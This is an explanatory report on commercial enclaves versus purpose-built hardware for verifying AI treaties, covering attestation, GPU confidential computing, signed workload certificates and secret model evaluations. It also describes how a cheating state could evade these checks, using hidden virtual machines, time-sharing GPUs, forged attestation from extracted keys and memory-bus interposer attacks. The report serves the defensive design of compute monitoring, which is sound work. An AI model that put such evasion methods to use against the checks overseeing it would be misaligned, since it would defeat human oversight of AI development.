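# Commercial Enclaves or Purpose-Built Secure Hardware for Verifying AI Treaties

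## What must verification hardware prove, and to whom?

Verification hardware for AI treaties lets one state check what another state's AI chips are doing without seeing the models, data or code on them. Much of it has been proposed but not built. The proposals focus on chips because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and people can count, locate and inspect chips, unlike data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that suppliers can withhold chips, and that the number of operations used to train a model gives a rough measure of what it can do.

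States would want such checks because a government that halts a training run while its rival carries on may lose an advantage and gain very little safety. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates what a state can find out by itself, through satellites and espionage, from what it can learn only with the other side's help. A satellite image can show a large new data centre but not whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model, and spies are unlikely to find that out for every building all year round. So the monitored state has to take part, and whatever it opens up to prove its good conduct may also expose its secrets.

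Two rival states might agree that neither will carry out an undeclared large training run in its data centres. The state being checked is the Prover, which has to show that it is complying, and the state checking it is the Verifier. Each state has to play both roles. The terms come from computer security by way of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. The paper defines a run as large if it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A Prover can also be a company, but Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, plans for the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cheat together.

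### The four checks

Checking begins with each state declaring, in confidence, which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for. Baker and colleagues split the Verifier's job into four subgoals. The table applies each subgoal to the example agreement and lists the kinds of device that might meet it.

| Subgoal | How a Prover could cheat in the example | Features on the chip | Devices beside the chip |
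|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A: declared work is described accurately | Declare inference (running a finished model for users) and train a new model instead | Signed records of the code and data behind each result | Copies of network traffic; re-running random pieces of the work |
| 1.B: declared work follows the rules | Little to break, unless the states add rules for declared runs, such as safety tests | Tests inside a protected part of the chip | Tests on separate, secured chips |
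| 2.A: nothing on known chips goes undeclared | Train on chips that the declaration lists as idle | Records that the Prover cannot delete or switch off | Traffic logs; power readings |
| 2.B: no chips are hidden | Build a secret cluster | Only chips that refuse forbidden work | Only locked server enclosures that refuse it |

A regime is about as strong as its weakest check. If the chances of catching a violation at the four points are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, a rational Prover cheats where the chance is lowest, so the overall chance of detection is roughly min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄). If hardware raises three of them to 99% but the chance of finding a hidden cluster is 20%, the overall chance is still about 20%. This is approximate because a Prover could also spread small violations over several checks so that none looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for instance setting the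 threshold for each check at half of the overall limit.

Verification hardware helps least with hidden chips, because it can only monitor the machine it is connected to. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for recording the traffic in and out of AI clusters, excludes undeclared clusters from its scope. The exception is a chip or server that blocks forbidden work wherever it is, but someone must first find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters that have no such lock. Without such locks, subgoal 2.B depends on people who track chips from manufacture to destruction, supported by satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Most of the argument over hardware is therefore about the other three subgoals.

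### How attestation works

The on-chip route starts from confidential computing, a set of chip features that isolate and encrypt a running workload so that the machine's operator cannot read or change it. The protected environment is called an enclave, or a trusted execution environment (TEE). Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who would rather not have to trust the company. A treaty's Verifier is in a similar position, because it wants facts about a machine that somebody else owns. It gets them through attestation, a signed report from the chip stating which software it loaded. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) and *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describe much the same sequence, which in the example would go like this.

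1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. From these the chip derives a private signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate saying that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The key and its circuitry are the root of trust, on which every later step depends.
2. When the machine starts, each stage of software computes a hash of the next stage before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, changes whenever the input does. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the application, and the chip stores the accumulated fingerprints, called the measurement, in a special register.
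3. The Verifier asks for a report and sends a nonce, a random number for one use only, so that the Prover cannot replay an old report from a more innocent day. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce, the measurement and the firmware versions. In the design of Trask and colleagues the report also carries a temporary public key that the enclave made at start-up. The Verifier can use it to open an encrypted channel that ends in that enclave and not in some other machine.
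4. The Verifier checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates up to the chip vendor's own. Without the chain it would know only that some key had signed a hash.
5. The Verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects. Ideally it works out that value itself, by compiling the published source code. If the build is reproducible, everyone who compiles the code gets a bit-for-bit identical program and hence the same hash. Otherwise the Verifier can see that the machine runs some fixed program, but not which one.

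Neither side should send anything secret into the enclave until all this is done. Even then, the Verifier has to take the vendor's word about the processor's microcode and security firmware, because they are closed source and no outsider can rebuild them. Both are part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must all work correctly for the security claim to hold.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to a much less demanding problem than treaty verification. It says that a passed check establishes only that the machine was launched with the approved software in a genuine enclave.

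A hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is benign. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins. An administrator could log in and change the code after the report is sent, and the report would still look perfect. Someone therefore has to read the source and decide that it does what the treaty requires. The measurement also has to cover everything that affects behaviour. Gloria Z cites a Trail of Bits security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which stressed that a setting outside the measurement can change what the software does while every hash still matches.

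The worse gap for the example agreement is that the report describes only one enclave, not the rest of the machine. Servers routinely run several virtual machines side by side, so the Prover could have one attest to harmless work while a second, unattested one trains a model. Gloria Z does a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the Verifier can account for 99% of the chips' work, the remaining 1% is still 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, an undetected banned run would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

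Baker and colleagues suggest a possible fix using secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. If the Prover could not turn off secure boot without being detected, the approved software could log everything the chip does, across all virtual machines. They list this as an open research problem, partly because a Prover could disguise its models and data to make the log misleading.

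Anyone who can extract a chip's key, or get the vendor to certify a new one, can sign a valid report about a machine that does not exist. Trask and colleagues say that their guarantees hold as long as the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer do not collude. *TrustMee* (2026), a system for checking attestation reports, similarly assumes that the cloud provider cannot interfere with the attestation function. That is a reasonable assumption for a hospital renting servers, but in the example the operator is a government, or answers to one, and the manufacturer may be subject to its laws.

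### What each side needs from the same device

The Verifier needs reports that the Prover cannot forge. Simply disabling the monitor would not help a cheat much, since the missing reports would give it away; the Prover has to make the monitor produce false output that holds up under later checks. Cankaya argues that the Verifier can live with less than perfect security here, because a Prover that wants to stay in the agreement has to stay hidden. If p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain from cheating, then cheating does not pay when

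p × C > G.

The Verifier can raise p by adding independent checks, since only one has to succeed. Cankaya raises two points that weaken this argument. First, the Prover can secretly rehearse an attack on a copy of the equipment until it works reliably. Second, a failed check does not show why it failed. A hash mismatch could result from fraud, faulty evaluation software or a stray cosmic ray, so a Prover caught once can claim a malfunction.

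The Prover worries about having a rival's equipment next to its most valuable machines. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and a thief needs only one copy. The Prover can take less comfort from the p × C > G reasoning, because punishing the thief does not bring the secret back. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose that both states use the same simple, published designs, scan the devices, and take a random sample apart. In many cases they would also keep the devices off the internet, so that the devices cannot easily send secrets out and the Verifier cannot send one command to thousands of them at once.

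If the Prover can read the Verifier's test questions, it can prepare for them, but if it can't, it has to worry that they are designed to extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues propose restricting the tests' output, ideally to pass or fail, which leaves very little room to smuggle secrets out.

Enclaves can in principle serve both parties. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, check by attestation that the enclave is running it, and submit their balances. The enclave outputs only the name of the richer one. The group has run a similar, real evaluation of one organisation's secret model using another's secret test questions.

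The millionaires must still trust the same chip. A Verifier would most readily trust a device made in its own factories, but the Prover has most reason to suspect that device. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), mutual confidence in existing chips is difficult to gain, even for a small, jointly trusted data centre.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-responsive, tamper-proof

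Because the Prover houses the machines, verification also depends on what happens when someone opens the case. Three terms describe different levels of protection. Tamper-evident equipment keeps a trace of interference that an inspector can find later. Tamper-responsive equipment detects the intrusion and erases its keys or shuts down. Tamper-proof equipment would resist any interference, whatever the attacker's budget.

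People use "tamper-proof" loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a reference page, relays a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. However, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that enclave designs have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attack for speed, so the customer has to trust the cloud operator to guard the hardware. In the example, the Prover is that operator.

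Ansari thinks that tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose nuclear safeguards do not depend on tamper-proof equipment. Tamper evidence requires inspections, but inspectors can check a sample of machines. If a Prover has altered a fraction f of its devices and the Verifier opens n at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% altered and 300 opened, that is 95%. This holds only if inspectors recognise every trace of tampering they see and the Prover cannot steer them towards clean machines. Inspectors may also discover tampering long after it happens. If they find a broken seal in June, the signing key may have leaked in March, so every report since then is in doubt.

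Tamper response closes that window, if the sensors work. But a false alarm can shut down a working machine, which brings back the Prover's fear of sabotage. Cankaya doubts that any such mechanism will give full assurance against a capable state in the near future, "if ever", and wants cameras, sensors or guards around the equipment for as long as it is in use.

People working on the problem have drawn three different conclusions from this. Gloria Z would build on commercial enclaves despite their flaws, because companies already want them for private AI services and so have their own reasons to make them more secure and easier to audit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for a purpose-built module, the flexHEG, with an open design that all parties can audit and an enclosure meant to withstand attack even by a state. Cankaya would have each side repeat the checks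 on processors it trusts and compare the results, so that no shared trusted chip is needed.

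## What can commercial enclaves already do for a treaty?

The best argument for commercial enclaves is that they are already in use. Cloud companies rent them out, AI companies run products on them, and the newest AI chips support them with a slowdown of a few per cent. The mathematical alternatives are much further from practical use. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model, but it slows inference by several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, cannot yet handle AI inference at a useful scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

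### From the CPU to the AI chip

An AI server contains one or two ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system and assign work, and several GPUs, the accelerators that do most of the calculation. Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protected a single application in a small region of the CPU's memory and required specially written software. Newer Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. Most programs run unchanged inside such a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them, still manages the memory but can read only encrypted data in it.

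A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so the CPU's encryption does not cover it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how NVIDIA joins the CPU and GPU. Hopper and Blackwell are successive generations of NVIDIA's AI chips.

1. The operator puts the GPU into confidential mode and restarts it. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it closes the routes by which an outsider could read a customer's data.
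2. The operator assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU then agree on a secret key, using a method (Diffie-Hellman key exchange) that works even if somebody is listening on the line.
3. The GPU produces its own attestation report, based on a key that NVIDIA fused into it at manufacture. No program runs on the GPU until the report has passed.
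4. The virtual machine encrypts its data and places it in a "bounce buffer", a patch of memory that anyone on the machine can read. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it inside its own protected memory, does the work and returns the encrypted result by the same route.
5. Before the virtual machine closes, the system clears the GPU's state. The keys disappear with the virtual machine.

Someone who taps the connection between the CPU and GPU therefore records only encrypted traffic. Each message also carries an authentication tag, and both ends count the messages, so the receiver rejects any message an attacker has altered or resent. Newer hardware can encrypt the connection directly and skip the bounce buffer, but only if the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them all support it.

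### Eight chips, or a whole rack

Training a leading model takes more than one GPU, so it matters how many GPUs one enclave can cover. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported a mode that gives eight Hopper GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, although the traffic between those GPUs travels unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. Ansari, relying on a 2025 paper by Petrie and colleagues, wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work spread over several of them, but that statement was already out of date.

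Blackwell closes that hole, because its NVLink hardware encrypts data at close to full speed. NVIDIA's August 2025 release listed confidential mode on Blackwell for single GPUs only. In a later thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirmed that eight-GPU servers were working with full NVLink encryption on a newer driver. NVIDIA's list of hardware validated for its confidential container software, *Supported Platforms*, now includes groups of Blackwell B200 GPUs.

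NVIDIA (2026) presented its next generation, Rubin, in January. The main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that works as one machine. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among its processors. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. However, in May, Red Hat (2026), which sells confidential computing software, described support for Rubin as still to come, and NVIDIA's list of validated platforms does not include the rack.

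| Generation | GPUs in one enclave | Traffic between GPUs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Up to 8 | Unencrypted | Validated by NVIDIA |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to 8 | Encrypted | B200 validated by NVIDIA; company test results for B300 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | NVIDIA's announcements |

Ansari's broader objection still holds after the correction. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 eight-GPU enclaves, or 139 racks of the newest kind. A training run across them needs software to encrypt traffic between enclaves, and the Verifier needs a way to confirm that all the enclaves belong to the same declared job. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude even the links between accelerators in one system from the scope of their design. A treaty would also have to cover accelerators from other makers. Gloria Z notes that Google and Apple mention protected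 accelerators in the designs of their private AI services.

Confidential mode slows inference on one server only slightly. In the test behind NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Blackwell B300 server with confidential mode on and then off, varying the prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. Confidential mode reduced throughput, the amount of text produced per second, by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The average loss was 3.9%, and only two of the 14 configurations reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. The slowdown comes largely from securing each piece of work that the CPU hands to the GPU, so it is smaller with a few big pieces than with many small ones.

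NVIDIA ran this test on its own product. It used an ordinary virtual machine as the baseline, so the result leaves out whatever a company loses by using virtual machines at all. The test also provides little evidence about training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

### Signed workload certificates

A treaty could use these features to check subgoal 1.A, whether the Prover has described its declared work accurately. An ordinary activity log is not much help, because the Prover can write whatever it likes in it. Baker and colleagues propose hardware-backed workload certificates, records whose credibility comes from the chip. Combining their on-chip layer with the declarations that Gloria Z describes gives roughly this procedure:

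1. The chip starts with system software that both sides have approved, and the Verifier confirms this by attestation.
2. The software records each job. An entry might state that at a certain time the server used model M on data X and produced outputs Y, with hashes in place of the model, data and outputs.
3. A key inside the enclave signs the record, so the Prover cannot write a different one afterwards.
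4. The software combines the records into a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and carries on until a single hash is left. The Prover sends that hash to the Verifier, which learns nothing about the work from it. But the Prover can no longer change, add or delete a record without changing the hash.
5. The Verifier picks records at random. For each one, the Prover shows that it belongs to the tree, which for a million records takes about 20 hashes, and then repeats the job in an enclave that keeps the model and data private. If the output doesn't match the record, the Verifier has found either a false declaration or a fault.

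The random checks need to cover only a small share of the work, by the same arithmetic that applies to opening a sample of devices. Repeating a job exactly is hard because the same model can give slightly different results on the same input, so Baker and colleagues treat controlling this randomness as part of the engineering.

A training run is too long to repeat in full, so inspectors need records that let them check it in segments. Ansari describes a proposal by Shavit in which the chip's firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and stores a hash of each one. Inspectors can then start from one snapshot, train on the data listed for the next segment, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. Ansari rates protocols of this type as still needing research, and Shavit regards a provably secure and efficient version as future work.

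Baker and colleagues see large potential benefits in the on-chip route, which offers more insight into what a chip is doing than any external device and could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. But their version requires much more than switching on a feature that NVIDIA already sells. They want open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection built into the leading AI chips, and a way to scan a finished chip to check that its layout matches the published design. Until there is substantial progress on problems like these, they expect that a Prover could get around the on-chip checks. According to Gloria Z, researchers have so far shown promising techniques with a small model inside a CPU enclave, but still have to test them on frontier models in real services.

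### A secret model and secret tests

Subgoal 1.B is to verify that declared work follows the rules, for instance that a model passes a safety test before release. This requires less of the enclave, which has to run one agreed program once rather than account for months of activity.

Commercial designers have already worked on a similar problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish a model owner, a data owner who sends questions to the model, and a service provider who supplies the machines, and they assume that none of them wants to trust the others. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* starts from the same three-way distrust. For a treaty, the Verifier's test questions take the place of the customer's data:

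1. Both sides read a program that loads a model, puts the questions to it, scores the answers and releases only the score. They compile it and note the expected hash.
2. The Prover's developer encrypts the model's weights, the Verifier encrypts the questions, and each side keeps its own key.
3. A confidential virtual machine starts with the program and its GPUs. It combines the CPU's attestation report with those from the GPUs.
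4. Each side checks the combined report. If it is satisfied, it sends its key into the enclave.
5. The program decrypts both secrets, runs the test and releases the score. The enclave then shuts down and the keys are gone.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has demonstrated this kind of evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The demonstration is evidence that a developer and a government body can test a model without revealing their secrets to each other. All the participants wanted it to work, so it doesn't show whether such an evaluation would work with a hostile state.

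A treaty also changes who needs protecting from whom. In commercial use, the model owner needs protection from the service provider, but a Prover that tests its own model in its own data centre fills both roles, so it doesn't need to hide the weights. The Verifier's program could still leak information, but the Prover can prevent much of that by reading the code and limiting the output. The Verifier's questions are at greater risk because they are decrypted on a machine the Prover owns. If the test runs on the Verifier's machines instead, the weights are at risk, and they are worth far more than the questions.

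The score is also useless if the Prover tests one model and deploys another. The enclave can compute a hash of the tested weights, which the Verifier can compare with the hash in later workload certificates. Gloria Z warns that the two sides can specify this hash too loosely, for instance by leaving the order of the weights open to hide the model's architecture. They can also take the hash too early, before the software converts the weights to a more compact format. In either case, a Prover might be able to produce two quite different models with the same hash without breaking the hash function.

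### Attested inference with a compulsory log

Gloria Z's main proposal is to apply the same machinery to an AI service while it is running. Several companies already sell what she calls verifiably confidential inference. A customer's app checks the server's attestation report before sending anything, and the company running the service cannot read the conversation. She notes that a treaty auditor could request the same report and read the same source code without seeing anybody's conversations.

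The software could then carry out the treaty's rules as well as protecting privacy. In her proposal, the approved program would

- pass every request through safety filters, and send suspicious ones to another private AI system for a decision;
- check that a user has permission, for instance through a signature or a proof of age that does not reveal the user's identity;
- record some facts about each run and the computing power it used, and regularly add a summary to a public log in which later changes are detectable.

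In the running example, the approved program would contain code for inference but not for training. A server running only that program could not secretly train a model. The log would also show how much of the server's capacity the declared service had used.

This works only if nobody can change the program after the measurement. The commercial designs include only the parts of the operating system that the service needs, without remote login or tools for installing new software. Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, uses a small boot program that is itself measured. The boot program enforces the approved settings, collects the GPUs' reports and adds the results to the report that the CPU signs.

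Operators could also try to send a particular customer's requests to a tampered server and everyone else's to an unmodified one. Companies counter this by hiding customers' identities from the routing system. A Verifier has the same problem on a larger scale, because the Prover would readily answer all its questions from one compliant rack. The Verifier therefore needs reports from every declared machine, not just from the service as a whole.

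Source code is harder than weights to keep secret from an auditor. An auditor can approve a program without seeing the weights, because the weights are just numbers the program operates on. But a leading developer's fast inference software is itself a trade secret, and Gloria Z is unsure whether an auditor can judge it properly while parts of it stay hidden.

### Why companies might do much of the work

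She doesn't expect governments to force AI companies to make their operations auditable, least of all quickly. She hopes companies will do it for profit. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have built private AI services on confidential virtual machines, and their customers want proof that nobody can read their data. That proof requires attestation, published code, reproducible builds and outside security audits. These are most of the things a treaty auditor would ask for, so the treaty could largely be a checklist applied to infrastructure that companies have already paid for.

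Cloud providers on both sides of a likely treaty negotiation also offer confidential virtual machines. Gloria Z lists the Chinese company Tencent among them, alongside Google and Microsoft's Azure. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that adopting GPU enclaves takes little effort because customers can move a model into one without changing its code.

AI developers have their own reason to want enclaves, which protect their models from theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which strongly recommends confidential computing for models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. For defence against the most capable attackers, RAND also asks that the enclave withstand physical attack. If developers pay for that level of protection for their own sake, using it to verify a treaty would add little cost.

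This argument has two weak points. Gloria Z admits the first, that a company gains little by making its product withstand an extreme adversary. Engineers tend to neglect security work that nobody pays for. They postpone updates, ignore revoked keys, or replace a real check with one that does nothing. She thinks a clever cheat would look for such lapses before trying a more exotic attack.

Customers want only some of what a treaty needs. A hospital that rents an enclave cares whether its own data is safe, but it would not pay to find out what the other machines in the building are doing. Commercial demand therefore helps with subgoals 1.A and 1.B but gives companies hardly any reason to solve subgoal 2.A, undeclared work on known chips.

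### Accounting for the whole machine

None of this prevents an unattested virtual machine from running beside an attested one, which Gloria Z calls "the gaping hole" in her plan. The problem is somewhat smaller on NVIDIA's hardware than that description suggests. In the supported set-ups, all GPUs in a server must be in confidential mode and assigned to one virtual machine at a time, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* excludes the usual methods of splitting a GPU among several users. A second virtual machine on that server would have only the CPU, which is impractical for training a large model. Because each GPU has its own key, a Verifier with a list of declared chips could also demand a report from each one.

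But these are the set-ups that NVIDIA supports, and a cheating government would not need NVIDIA's support. Even within them, the Prover can run the approved virtual machine for most of the day, shut it down, train for a while in another one and then start the approved one again. NVIDIA says that attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, so a Verifier that requested attestation only then would miss the change. If every GPU in Gloria Z's data centre did hidden work for about 14 minutes a day, the Prover would have 1% of the data centre's capacity, enough to reach the threshold for a banned run in under four months.

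Frequent, unpredictable requests for fresh reports would make this riskier for the Prover. Gloria Z also suggests testing what is in a GPU's memory. The Verifier asks for a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights, and a GPU that has moved them out to make room for something else cannot answer in time. Meters for power and network traffic could show whether the declared jobs account for all the building's activity. She hopes combining these signals would be enough, since the Prover would have to falsify all of them consistently, but she says this problem has no settled design.

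Ansari notes that the H100 already has performance counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. He considers adapting them the cheapest way to meter a chip, but also the most vulnerable to cheating, because they were made for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. NVIDIA turns them off in full confidential mode, since a spy could use them to work out what a customer's program is doing. This protects the Prover's secrets but deprives the Verifier of one of its best measurements. A chipmaker could perhaps let only the approved software read the counters, but ordinary customers have little reason to ask for this.

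### What supporters have to accept

Anyone who builds a treaty on these products has to trust the companies that make them. The combined report from a GPU server depends on NVIDIA's key and on one from Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA also offers the service that compares reports with the expected values. All three companies are American. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable, and she finds the vendors' control of the keys the hardest part of the approach to accept. She suggests spreading trust over keys from several parties, or deriving a chip's identity from tiny random differences in its manufacture so that no company has to supply a key.

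Supporters of commercial enclaves must also accept closed designs for now. Gloria Z became more hopeful about this after seeing companies back OpenTitan and Caliptra, projects that publish open designs for the security components of chips. Some open designs are already used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Even with an open root of trust, the rest of a GPU would still be closed, and auditors would also have to check whether the factory followed the published design.

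Finally, the makers designed the protection for a commercial data centre. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks and basic physical attacks, such as a recorder on a memory connection, among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential mode should stop, but they place sophisticated physical attacks outside its scope. Gloria Z believes years of testing and repair can fix many of these weaknesses, but accepts that current enclaves are too vulnerable to protect a treaty from a state that has the machines in its own buildings.

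## Why is a state adversary harder to stop than a dishonest cloud operator?

A dishonest cloud operator risks its business if it reads a customer's data. A government that cheats on a treaty keeps the machines in its own buildings, can work on them for years and stands to gain an AI model that its rival has forgone. Gloria Z adds that such a government may have had access to the data centre before any monitoring began, and may have an enormous intelligence service and leverage over the chip vendors.

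Commercial enclaves have to meet a lower standard than treaty verification hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group that includes the main chip and software companies. According to Bertani et al. in *Confidential Computing*, it aims to make attacks by a machine's owner or operator "not economically or logically viable". A protection that added $1 million to the cost of an attack would deter most companies from reading a customer's records, but it would do little to deter a government that wanted a banned frontier model.

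| | Customer against cloud operator | Verifier against Prover state |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the machine? | A company that the customer chose and can leave | The Prover, whom the Verifier cannot replace |
| For how long? | While the customer's work runs there | From delivery to destruction, with spare machines for practice |
| With what laboratory? | Typically a rogue employee's tools | Whatever the national laboratories have |
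| With what hold over the vendor? | That of a large customer | Laws, secret orders, agents in the supply chain |
| What does one undetected success bring? | A customer's data | A banned model, or a rival's model weights |

The security blog Unmitigated Risk traces the problem to the original purpose of Intel's SGX, which was mainly to protect films and other media on desktop computers from the computer's owner. That owner was also an adversary, but a successful attack yielded only one key or one film. Cloud companies then adopted SGX for servers because it already existed and building something new would have taken years. Using it for treaties would again extend it beyond its original purpose, this time against a much stronger adversary.

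### What the vendors leave out

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four kinds of attacker. The first is a tenant who rents space on the same machine, and the second is a malicious administrator who controls the machine's software. The third is a physical attacker who can touch the hardware. The fourth is the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, including anyone powerful enough to coerce suppliers. Vendors try to stop the tenant and the administrator, but they exclude physical and supply-chain attackers from the threats they cover. A Prover state is both an administrator and a physical attacker from the first day, and it may be able to coerce suppliers as well.

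AMD and Intel both say physical attacks are out of scope for their enclaves. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a reply to one of the attacks described below, AMD says it therefore plans no fix. Intel says the memory encryption in its server chips gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection if that person alters memory or replays old contents.

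The security expert Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Intel can answer that it published the limits of that protection in 2021. But according to ANSSI, commercial providers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running the work on one's own premises, which would imply that it resists physical attack.

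ANSSI considers the technology too weak even against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks through software, which is the threat the vendors do claim to address. The agency still recommends turning it on as an extra layer of defence, but advises customers who think their provider may be hostile to switch to one they trust or use their own hardware in a controlled building. A Verifier can do neither, because it has to check the Prover's machines where they are. It can't rely on an official certificate either. Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, has no standard for enclaves that run work remotely, and none of the main platforms has gone through an evaluation.

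### The attack record

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on server enclaves. Each used an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Stated cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham) | $50 | The ability to read and change memory protected by SGX |
| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | Up to $1,000 | Secrets from SGX, including attestation keys |
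| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from newer Intel and AMD servers |

The $50 figure comes from SecurityWeek, and the test-equipment company Keysight (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the first two attacks. Those two attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the current type, and therefore on the processors that now host confidential virtual machines. The researchers said they took secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025).

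They could then forge attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged Intel report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements. The attack also affects NVIDIA's AI chips because their confidential mode requires a host CPU with Intel's or AMD's protection, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. The researchers showed that a stolen CPU key lets an attacker run AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs with no enclave protection. In the running example, a Prover could use such a key to train a banned model while its attestation reports showed the approved inference program.

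The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Those are serious obstacles for an outside criminal, but a Prover already has both.

The vendors' replies do little to help a Verifier. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and maintains its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel has not listed WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. It recommends an integrity mode, available on its newer server chips, for additional protection against attacks that tamper with memory, such as Battering RAM, but doesn't claim that this mode stops devices that only observe memory traffic, such as those used in WireTap and TEE.fail.

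More attacks followed in 2026, some of which need no access to the hardware. Unmitigated Risk lists StackWarp, a January result that lets a hostile host interfere with programs inside confidential virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors. It also describes TDXRay, in which researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reconstructed users' prompts word for word from an encrypted virtual machine running a language model. They worked out the text from which parts of memory the program used, without breaking the encryption.

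The *TDXRay* paper applies directly to secret safety tests, because the Verifier's questions would be prompts on a machine the Prover controls. AMD says in its own document of the same name that the paper reveals no new flaw in its products, since such leaks are known, documented and out of scope. It advises programmers to write software whose behaviour doesn't depend on the secret data. A Verifier could insist on such software for its tests, but would then have to check every component that handles the questions.

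On 31 March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. The key protects other keys that Intel fused into the hardware, so no update can repair the damage. Nobody has demonstrated the same attack on current server chips.

Baker and colleagues report that Intel also counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. That count is a poor guide to how easily a state could cheat, because it doesn't reflect how serious the flaws were and it rises when a company searches harder. The 2025 attacks are better evidence. Small university teams extracted working signing keys from up-to-date servers with equipment that cost less than a laptop. Outsiders can't tell how much further a national laboratory could get.

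### One stolen key, or all of them

The damage from a stolen signing key depends on whose key it is and on what else the Verifier checks.

If the Verifier accepts any report whose certificate leads back to Intel or AMD, the Prover could buy a second-hand server abroad, extract its key in a laboratory and use that one key to forge reports for a whole data centre. The Verifier can prevent this with a registry that ties every declared machine to its own public key. Attestation reports already identify the individual processor, and Intel suggests that owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. Intel intends this to reassure customers that their machine is in a well-guarded building. The Verifier would learn only that the machine is in the Prover's building, but it could use the same certificates to build the registry.

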